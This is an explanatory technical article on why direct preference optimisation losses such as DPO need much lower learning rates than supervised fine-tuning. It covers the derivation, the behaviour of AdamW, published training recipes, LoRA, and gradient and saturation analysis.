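# Why direct preference objectives are so sensitive to learning rate and beta

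## What do preference losses optimise, and what do the learning rate and beta set?

Direct preference objectives are loss functions that train a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one of the two. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other, without a separate model to score the responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these objectives, DPO. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

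DPO's results depend heavily on two settings, the learning rate and beta (β). The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, while beta in theory sets how far the finished model may drift from the starting model.

### Log-probabilities, supervised fine-tuning and AdamW

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y | x) where π is the model, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for a response of a few hundred tokens, so practitioners use its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Its unit is the nat. A response that gains one nat becomes about 2.7 times as probable, and one that gains five nats becomes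 about 148 times as probable.

SFT raises the log-probability of example responses. Its loss for one response is

SFT loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier, with the vocabulary as the set of classes and the next token of the example as the correct answer. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for SFT in the open-source library TRL, gives the same formula, and the loss that TRL logs during training is the average per token.

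Training lowers a loss by following its gradient g, which gives, for each parameter θ, how fast the loss changes as θ changes. In the simplest method the new value of θ is θ − αg, where α is the learning rate. Language models rarely train this way. Their usual optimiser is AdamW, a variant of the Adam method that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

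m ← b₁m + (1 − b₁)g

v ← b₂v + (1 − b₂)g²

The constants b₁ and b₂ are typically 0.9 and 0.999. (Kingma and Ba write them β₁ and β₂, but they have nothing to do with the β of DPO.) Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − b₁ᵗ and 1 − b₂ᵗ at step t to give corrected values m̂ and v̂. The AdamW update, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) sets it out, is then

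θ ← θ − αλθ − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The term αλθ is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated weight decay from the gradient averages, which is the only difference between AdamW and Adam. TRL sets λ to zero by default for both SFT and DPO, which makes the two optimisers identical.

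Adam divides the average gradient by a measure of its typical size, so multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the step almost unchanged, because m̂ and √v̂ grow by the same factor. Kingma and Ba showed that, except when gradients are very sparse, no parameter moves by much more than the learning rate α in one step. A parameter that moved by about α in the same direction for a thousand steps would travel about 0.02 at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and about 0.001 at 10⁻⁶.

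### From preferences to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. To learn from such pairs one needs some account of how preferences arise, and DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate players from the results of their games. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y_c to y_r depends only on the gap between the two scores:

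P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of one gives about 0.73.

Before DPO, the usual way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a reward model to the preferences, then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that scored well. A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was fitted on, so the second stage also penalised the language model for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model π_ref. The full objective is to maximise

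average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence from the reference model.

The derivation of DPO starts from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. Written out, the quantity to maximise is the average, over responses from π, of

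r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would itself be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values over all possible responses do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one, at the cost of an extra term −log Z(x) that does not depend on π and so has no effect on which π is best. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. The best model is therefore

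π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal model is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting more extreme. The formula is of little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

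The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both, and it drops out of the subtraction. What remains contains only log-probabilities that a computer can calculate. Putting the model under training, π, in the place of π_opt and minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

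DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = [log π(y_c | x) − log π_ref(y_c | x)] − [log π(y_r | x) − log π_ref(y_r | x)]

The margin Δ is the change, in nats, in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's since training began. The loss depends on the four log-probabilities only through Δ.

Each bracket, multiplied by β, is the *implicit reward* of its response. This is the reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, under which the current model would already be the ideal one. Notation varies, which causes some confusion. Lambert's *Lecture 6* uses Δ for a single response's implicit reward, with β already inside it. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the "margins" that TRL logs also include β (they are βΔ, not Δ), so a reader has to divide them by β to recover a change in nats.

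In theory, a smaller β lets the model depart further from the reference model. Suppose that 73 people in 100 prefer the first of two responses, which corresponds to a reward gap of one. The ideal model then has βΔ = 1, so its margin Δ is 1/β, which is 2 nats if β is 0.5, 10 if β is 0.1, and 100 if β is 0.01. Separately, β also scales the gradient of the loss. Most real datasets, however, hold only one verdict for each pair, and on one such pair taken alone the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as Δ grows.

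The learning rate does not appear in this derivation. In theory, β determines the optimal policy, and the learning rate only affects how the optimiser reaches it.

### Where training starts, and a running example

DPO training normally starts with two identical models. Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model as both the reference and the starting point for training. No suitable SFT model existed for their dialogue experiments, so they made one by fine-tuning a base model on the chosen responses. TRL also uses the initial model as the reference if the user supplies no other. At the first step, the two log-probabilities in each bracket are therefore equal, and Δ is zero for every pair. Since σ(0) is one half, the loss starts at −log(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693, regardless of the data, the model or β. If a run starts from its own reference model and its first logged loss is clearly different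 from this value, the run probably has a bug.

The example used throughout is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response of 300 tokens each, with β set to 0.1. The table gives the loss at several margins. Its last column assumes that the chosen response's log-probability rises and the rejected one's falls by the same amount, with the changes spread evenly over the 600 tokens.

| Margin Δ (nats) | βΔ | Modelled probability of the recorded preference | Loss | Average change per token (nats) |
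|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.017 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.083 |

A margin of ten nats cuts the initial loss by more than half. To reach that margin on 300-token responses, the model has to make each token of the chosen response about 1.7 per cent more probable and each token of the rejected one about 1.7 per cent less probable. Nobody reading samples would notice a change of that size in a single token, but over 300 tokens it makes the chosen response about 148 times as probable as before and reduces the probability of the rejected one by the same factor.

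### The original settings and the puzzle they leave

Rafailov and colleagues trained with β = 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which they raised linearly from zero over the first 150 steps. For summarising Reddit posts, they changed only β, to 0.5. They used RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam that also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size but does not correct for that estimate starting at zero. Kingma and Ba found that omitting this correction can cause very large early steps, which a gradual warm-up helps to limit.

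With these settings, DPO looked easy to use. On the summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues said they had not meaningfully tuned β, and described DPO as stable and as a "simple classification loss". The formula itself fits that description, because −log σ(βΔ) is the loss of logistic regression, one of the best-behaved problems in statistics.

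Other people found it harder. Lambert recalls a delay after the paper's release while practitioners worked out which data and settings to use, "specifically, surprisingly low learning rates". The surprise is a little odd, because the paper's own default was already 10⁻⁶, but that is low by the standards of SFT, and it is natural to carry over a rate that has just worked on the same model. TRL uses AdamW with the same constants for both methods, yet its default learning rate is still 20 times higher for SFT (2 × 10⁻⁵) than for DPO (10⁻⁶).

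Recent experiments use similar values. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on Qwen3 models at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, then ran DPO on a grid whose common core covered learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. Even on a grid built around such low rates, the worst combinations of learning rate and β produced models that scored below the SFT model they started from.

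A developer who moves from SFT to DPO without changing the learning rate will usually ruin the model, and it is hard to see why from the formula. Both methods minimise a classification loss on the same network, and DPO starts from the parameters that SFT has just produced. A difference in the overall size of their gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because AdamW cancels it. Kingma and Ba even listed it among Adam's advantages that the right order of magnitude for the learning rate α is often easy to know in advance.

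## How much smaller are the learning rates that work, and what goes wrong above them?

Most published recipes use a learning rate 10 to 80 times lower for preference training than for SFT. At the extremes, Meta used the same rate in both stages for Llama 3, while the Allen Institute for AI used a rate roughly a thousand times lower for preference training than for SFT on its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model.

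### What published recipes use

The search Lambert recalls for workable DPO settings lasted until about autumn 2023. That October, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) described a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same DPO settings for Tülu 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They described the low rate as "required for stable and effective DPO training". To their surprise, the settings also gave stable training at 13 and 70 billion parameters.

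The institute used the same rate again for its first OLMo model (*OLMo*, 2024) and for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024). *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a small multilingual model, mainly follows Tülu 3 and uses the same rate. The table compares these recipes with those in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which covers the SmolLM3 model, and *Olmo 3* (2025).

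| Model | SFT rate | Preference rate | Ratio | Batch size (SFT / preference) | Epochs (SFT / preference) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Historical, 2023–2024* | | | | | | |
| Zephyr 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 | 512 / 32 | 1 / 3 | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Tülu 2 7B and 13B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 | 128 / 32 | 2 / 3 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Tülu 2 70B | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 128 / 32 | 2 / 3 | Ivison and colleagues |
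| OLMo 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | – | 3 / 3 | *OLMo* |
| Llama 3 405B | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | – | – | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 128 / – | 2 / 1 | *Tulu 3* |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 128 / – | 2 / 1 | *Tulu 3* |
| *2025* | | | | | | |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 20 | – | – | Hugging Face |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 1M tokens / 128 | 2 / 1 | *Olmo 3* |
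| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 625 | 1M tokens / 128 | 2 / 1 | *Olmo 3* |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, averaged | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1,400 and 700 | 4M tokens / 128 | 2 / 1 | *Olmo 3* |
| Gamayun 1.5B | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 128 / 64 | 2 / 1 | *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* |

Excluding Llama 3, the preference rates differ by a factor of about 14 and the SFT rates by a factor of 50, so much of the variation in the ratio comes from SFT. Between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, the ratio for the smallest model fell from 40 to 10 while the DPO rate stayed at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Tülu 3 found that its software weighted tokens unevenly when it averaged the SFT loss over parts of a batch, so it switched to summing the loss. That required a new search for the SFT rate, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. The first OLMo has a ratio of only 4 because it took its DPO settings from Tülu 2 but picked an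 unusually low SFT rate after small pilot experiments.

For training that updates all of a model's parameters, a range of around 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ describes the table better than any fixed ratio does. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several developers took 5 × 10⁻⁷ from Zephyr, directly or through one intermediary, and most of the rows come from two organisations, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute. As recently as October 2026, *WildTrace* (2026) described experiments that reused the Olmo 3 Instruct rates of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, though with preference batches of 32 pairs instead of 128.

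A variation on Zephyr's recipe suggests that Zephyr could also have used a lower DPO learning rate. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, kept Zephyr's datasets and SFT learning rate but ran DPO at a peak of 10⁻⁷, five times lower than Zephyr's. The resulting model scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks out of ten, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr. But *NeMo-Aligner* also used batches 16 times larger and a β of 0.0003 instead of 0.1, and started DPO from a slightly better SFT model, so the result cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate.

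The Olmo 3 Think models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, were trained at the lowest rates. The institute's researchers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and kept the combination that did best on their development tests. For the 7B model, they used 150,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,170 steps. The learning rate peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁸ and then declined to zero, so even a parameter that moved in the same direction at every step would have changed by only about 0.00005. Changes this small were still enough to raise the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 67.8 to 75.1, and its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7. The model lost two points on an easier mathematics test and two on following precise instructions.

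### Why Llama 3 could use the same rate twice

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in both SFT and DPO, and set β to 0.1 for DPO. That DPO learning rate is 20 times Zephyr's and 50 times that of Tülu 3 70B, which is much closer to Llama 3 405B in size than Zephyr is. This seems to contradict the idea that preference losses need small learning rates.

However, Meta modified DPO in two ways. It added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the log-probability of chosen responses from falling, which DPO alone does not prevent. It also removed formatting tokens, such as the markers that end a turn, from the DPO loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* presents both changes as ways to stabilise training, so Meta evidently ran into instability.

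Other parts of the recipe may have helped too. DPO ran for fewer steps than SFT, which took 8,500 to 9,000. Meta discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the responses, and trained mainly on recent responses from its own best models, which resembled what the model under training would write. It also averaged the parameters of models from several runs. Batch size matters too, because it affects how noisy each step is. It is not known which of these made 10⁻⁵ workable. Llama 3 shows that a DPO-based recipe can work at the SFT learning rate, but it is poor evidence that the unmodified loss can.

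### The SmolLM3 learning-rate ablation

A recipe gives only the learning rate its developers chose. Finding out what happens at other rates requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one setting and holds the rest fixed. Hugging Face published one for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer immediately or first reason at length, which is called extended thinking.

The developers built the preference data from two other models, taking each chosen response from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. They had trained their SFT checkpoint at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and they ran preference training from it at rates between 10⁻⁷ (200 times lower) and 10⁻⁵ (half the SFT rate).

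These runs used APO-zero, a variant of DPO that had done best in an earlier comparison on tasks outside the training data. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, but APO-zero has a separate term for each, so it favours raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's, relative to the reference model. Plain DPO might have tolerated a somewhat different range of learning rates.

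With extended thinking, learning rates about ten times below the SFT rate (around 2 × 10⁻⁶) improved on the SFT model, and every higher rate gave worse results. Without extended thinking, performance varied less and peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶. That peak came mostly from a single benchmark, LiveCodeBench, so the developers chose 10⁻⁶ for their SmolLM3 runs. A developer who tested only short answers might well have picked 5 × 10⁻⁶ and damaged the model's long reasoning without noticing. The very low rates for Olmo 3 Think also suggest that long reasoning requires lower learning rates, although its developers also changed the data between the Think and Instruct models.

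Hugging Face advises scanning learning rates 5 to 20 times below the SFT rate, and considers it highly likely that the best one lies in that range. For SmolLM3 the range is 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. The final choice was at the bottom of it, and the best rate for short answers was just outside it. Zephyr, the smaller Tülu 2 models and all three Olmo 3 models used rates more than 20 times below their SFT rates. Hugging Face also cites Zephyr for the finding that preference training works best at about a tenth of the SFT rate, but Zephyr's own preference training used a fortieth. The recommended range is a sensible place to start a search, but a developer whose best result is at the bottom of it should try lower rates too.

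### Symptoms of too high a rate

In 2024, Meng, Xia and Chen proposed SimPO, a preference loss that doesn't use a reference model. They consider the learning rate the most important setting in preference training, and they warn users of their code that a rate as high as 10⁻⁵ can make a model write incoherent sentences or repeat itself completely.

Milder damage may show up only in tests. SmolLM3's extended thinking got worse at learning rates that preserved or improved its short answers. Extended thinking may suffer first because a long chain of reasoning gives a model many more chances to make an error, and one error can spoil the final answer. Hugging Face did not test this explanation.

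Any of these symptoms could have a cause other than the learning rate. Meta also saw responses that repeated themselves at the end or stopped abruptly, but it suspected that formatting tokens were the cause. Chosen and rejected responses all contain the same formatting tokens, so the loss pushes the probability of these tokens up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. If Meta is right, a lower learning rate would slow the damage without removing its cause.

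Training for too long can also look like training at too high a learning rate. When the Olmo 3 developers varied the number of preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on the 2024 AIME were still improving at that point. The developers therefore treat learning rate and dataset size as two ways of controlling the total amount of optimisation.

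A low learning rate does not prevent every drop in performance either. Ivison and colleagues trained their 70B model at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6 to 95.1 per cent but lowered its score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 53.6 to 35.8. At the same learning rate, the 13B model lost 13.5 points on TydiQA and the 7B model lost only 1.9. The preference data may have caused these drops, but only runs at other learning rates could settle that.

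### Supervised fine-tuning has a ceiling too

SFT is also sensitive to the learning rate. In Hugging Face's SFT sweep, which used a smaller dataset, rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ gave better average results than larger rates, and scores on the 2025 AIME problems dropped sharply above 10⁻⁵. The best rate also varied with the model family, the model's size and whether the software packed several short examples into one sequence.

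The ratio of 20 for SmolLM3 compares its preference learning rate, 10⁻⁶, with the 2 × 10⁻⁵ of its final SFT run. The better rates in the SFT sweep were only 3 to 10 times higher than 10⁻⁶. A fairer comparison is between the rates above which long reasoning suffered, which were about 10⁻⁵ in SFT and about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in preference training, a factor of about five. This estimate is rough because the two sweeps used different data, but it is much smaller than the ratios of 40 or 625 in the table.

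SFT seems to tolerate a broad range of learning rates. Mahadik and colleagues, whose DPO grid covered Qwen3 models of several sizes, also tried five SFT rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. No moderate rate was best for every model size or performance measure, so they used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for all the models because it was safely within the range that worked.

Preference training can be just as tolerant of high learning rates on some tasks. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) sweeps DPO rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ on paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The lowest rate did slightly better, but the differences were small, even though all of these rates are at least ten times Zephyr's. The chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was the incorrect one, so the model had no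 long passage of text to keep coherent. The sweep covered only a fourfold range, so it does not show the highest rate that works for such a task, but it suggests that the safe rate depends on the kind of response as well as on the loss.

### Adapters need higher rates in both stages

All the rates in the table are for full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter of the model. Many developers with less hardware use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only two much thinner matrices, B and A. The layer then computes with W + BA, usually with a constant scaling factor on BA.

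B normally starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original at first. After one step of Adam, each entry of B is about as large as the learning rate, and the product BA multiplies those entries by the small random numbers in A. The effective weights therefore usually move by much less than the learning rate at first, which is one reason LoRA needs larger rates.

Two papers use higher SFT learning rates with LoRA than without it. Ivison and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning of most of their models. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* uses 2 × 10⁻⁴ with LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁵ without it.

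DPO learning rates are also higher with LoRA. The lowest of these examples, the peak of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), is still six times Zephyr's rate. DPO improved the 8-billion-parameter Hermes 3 only modestly and the larger versions negligibly, so the developers kept the SFT versions of the larger models. It is unclear whether a higher rate would have helped those models.

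*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares three learning rates for training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge legal answers, using DPO with LoRA. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ the model reached 73.7 per cent accuracy on the test set. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it learned too slowly to find a good solution in three epochs and reached only 70.5 per cent. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ training became less stable, and the size of the gradient spiked on pairs that concerned refusals to answer. Each figure comes from a single run, but results varied by only about 0.6 points across three random seeds in a related run, so the gap between the two lower rates is probably real.

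The best rate in that experiment, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is the same as the rate Zephyr's developers used for full SFT and 40 times their DPO rate. A DPO rate copied from a LoRA recipe could therefore be far too high for full fine-tuning. The gap between SFT and DPO rates remains with LoRA. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports LoRA training at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT, again 40 times the DPO rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which was used with a β of 0.1.

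## Why does a step that suits supervised fine-tuning overshoot on a preference loss?

At a learning rate that suits SFT, DPO usually moves the model much further than the preference data require. A small change in each token's probability is enough to fit a preference, and the DPO loss does little to correct a step that goes too far. Larger gradients explain little of this overshoot, because AdamW removes most of their effect.

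The DPO loss on a single pair has no minimum to jump past, so "overshoot" here means changing log-probabilities far more than the preference requires. The extra change barely lowers the loss any further but can disturb everything else the model writes.

### The two gradients side by side

The gradient of the SFT loss on one response is

−∇log π(y_c | x)

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to all the model's parameters. For DPO, the derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and here z is βΔ. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities drop out of the derivative of Δ. The chain rule then gives the DPO gradient:

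−β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x)]

The first term in the bracket is the one SFT on the chosen response would use. DPO subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response, then multiplies the result by β and by a weight, σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits DPO into a loss that pushes the chosen response up and a loss that pushes the rejected one down, with the same weight on both. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats that weight as part of an effective learning rate, which in DPO adapts to each response and can be negative.

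The two losses also weight tokens differently, because TRL averages the SFT loss over tokens, whereas DPO sums over the tokens of each response and averages only over pairs. In the running example, with 300-token responses, equal batch sizes and a β of 0.1, each token's relative weight at the start is 1/300 in SFT and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in DPO, which is 15 times as large. The ratio would be 75 at a β of 0.5 and 1.5 at a β of 0.01. The whole gradient is not necessarily larger by the same factor, because the chosen and rejected terms partly cancel where the two responses have similar content.

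### Why larger gradients are not the main cause

The factor of 15 does not explain the gap between published SFT and DPO learning rates, though it is close in size. If it did, the gap would nearly close at a β of 0.01. Mahadik and colleagues got their best results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at that β, with learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat quality and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for standard capability tests, which are 75 and 15 times lower than their SFT rate.

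AdamW explains why the factor matters so little. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, wrote the DPO gradient as βh, where h is everything except the leading β, and put it through Adam's two running averages. Leaving out weight decay, the update becomes

−α · m̂ₕ / (√v̂ₕ + ε/β)

where m̂ₕ and v̂ₕ are the averages of h and of its square. The leading β has cancelled everywhere except next to ε. The same algebra applies to any other constant factor, including the one that comes from summing over tokens instead of averaging.

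The cancellation fails if β is so small that ε/β is comparable to √v̂ₕ. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Kruzhilov estimated from training logs that AdamW's first steps shrink by half at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a Qwen3 model and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a Mamba-2 model. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew during training. Kruzhilov trained LoRA adapters, and the thresholds may differ for full fine-tuning, but even the Mamba-2 threshold would have to be about a thousand times higher to matter at a β of 0.01.

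Gradient clipping is another exception. Before Adam computes its averages, clipping scales down any gradient whose total length exceeds a limit. If every batch exceeds the limit, all the gradients end up the same length and a constant factor in the loss has no effect. If only some batches exceed it, a larger factor pushes more of them over the limit, which reduces their influence relative to the others.

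Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such averages, so its updates are proportional to the gradient. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which log-probability ratios depend linearly on the parameters. In that model, one step on a pair changes the parameters by αβσ(−βΔ)δ, where δ is the difference between the features of the two responses. With SGD, a gradient 15 times larger would call for a learning rate 15 times smaller, but the recipes that show the gap between SFT and DPO learning rates rarely use SGD.

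AdamW does not cancel differences between preference pairs or changes in the gradient during a run, at least not quickly. It also does not change the gradient's direction. One or more of these factors, or how far the model needs to move, must explain the low learning rates.

### The distance to saturation

A pair has largely saturated once its weight, σ(−βΔ), has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, which happens when βΔ reaches ln 19, or about 2.94. The table converts this into changes in log-probability for the running example, assuming as before that the two responses move equally far in opposite directions and that the change is spread evenly across 600 tokens. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

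| β | Margin at saturation (nats) | Change per token (nats) | Effect on each token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.01 | 1% up or down |
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.05 | 5% up or down |
| 0.01 | 294 | 0.49 | 63% up or 39% down |

SFT can raise a response's log-probability much further before its gradient shrinks. Suppose the 300-token chosen response starts at an average loss of 1 nat per token, or a typical token probability of 0.37. Its log-probability can rise by up to 300 nats before every token is certain, and an SFT run that lowers the average loss to 0.7 raises it by 90 nats. A gain of 15 nats, the chosen response's share of the margin at a β of 0.1, raises the typical token probability only from 0.37 to 0.39. By then, the SFT gradient has hardly changed, but the DPO gradient has lost nine tenths of its weight.

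Kruzhilov's logs allow a rough estimate of how much of this distance one step could cover. The Qwen3 run trained 33 million LoRA parameters, and the gradient of a batch's average margin had a length of about 178 near the start. If AdamW moves every parameter by the learning rate α, the step has length α × √33,000,000, or about 5,700α. It can add at most the product of the two lengths to the margin, which is roughly a million times α. That is 5 nats at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a typical LoRA learning rate for DPO, and about 200 nats at 2 × 10⁻⁴, a typical LoRA rate for SFT. The SFT figure is seven times the distance to saturation at a β of 0.1.

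Real steps change the margin by less than this, because the estimate assumes that every parameter moves in the most effective direction and that the margin responds linearly. Warm-up also makes the first steps smaller. The estimate applies only to the pairs in that batch, and it varies greatly between models. The same calculation for the Mamba-2 run gives only 5 nats at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Still, it shows that a normal SFT learning rate can cover the whole distance in a few steps.

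The estimate can also get worse during a run. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the length of the DPO gradient before clipping. It averaged 29.9 over the first 83 steps and 90.3 over the rest of the run, even though the weight on each pair was falling. The average of σ(βΔ)σ(−βΔ) fell from 0.250 to 0.237, which would put the later weight at about 0.39 if all pairs were alike. For the total to triple despite that fall, the gradient of the margin must have grown almost fourfold. AdamW keeps the parameter step about the same size, but each step then changes the log-probabilities more. The gradient also grew in Kruzhilov's runs, 15-fold for Qwen3 and several thousandfold for Mamba-2, at values of β so small that the weight hardly changed. SFT gradients may grow too, so a proper comparison would track both on the same model.

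Response length helps explain why the DPO runs on paraphrase detection in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* tolerated high learning rates. Each response was just a label. With the β of 0.2 used in the learning-rate sweep, the loss saturates at a margin of about 15 nats. If a label is a single token, its log-probability has to move by about 7 nats, compared with 0.05 nats for each token of a long response.

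Distance to saturation cannot fully explain the overshoot, however. At a β of 0.01, the distance is ten times as long as at 0.1 and comparable to what SFT covers, yet Mahadik and colleagues still needed low learning rates at that β. The weight of 0.39 implied by Qu and colleagues' figures also suggests that a normal run stops well short of saturation. With a small β, training can apparently damage the model long before the weight shrinks enough to slow it down.

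### Pushing a token down does not limit itself

A model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The derivative of log pᵢ, the log-probability of token i, is 1 − pᵢ with respect to the token's own logit and −pₖ with respect to the logit of any other token k. Training that raises this probability therefore pushes token i's logit up in proportion to 1 − pᵢ, which is 0.5 when pᵢ is 0.5, 0.1 when it is 0.9 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. As pᵢ approaches 1, the gradient on every logit approaches zero.

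Training that lowers the token's probability uses the same derivative with the sign reversed. As the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01 to 0.0001, 1 − pᵢ rises from 0.5 to 0.99 to 0.9999, so the push on the logit grows and then stays near its maximum. The logit has no lower limit, so the log-probability has none either.

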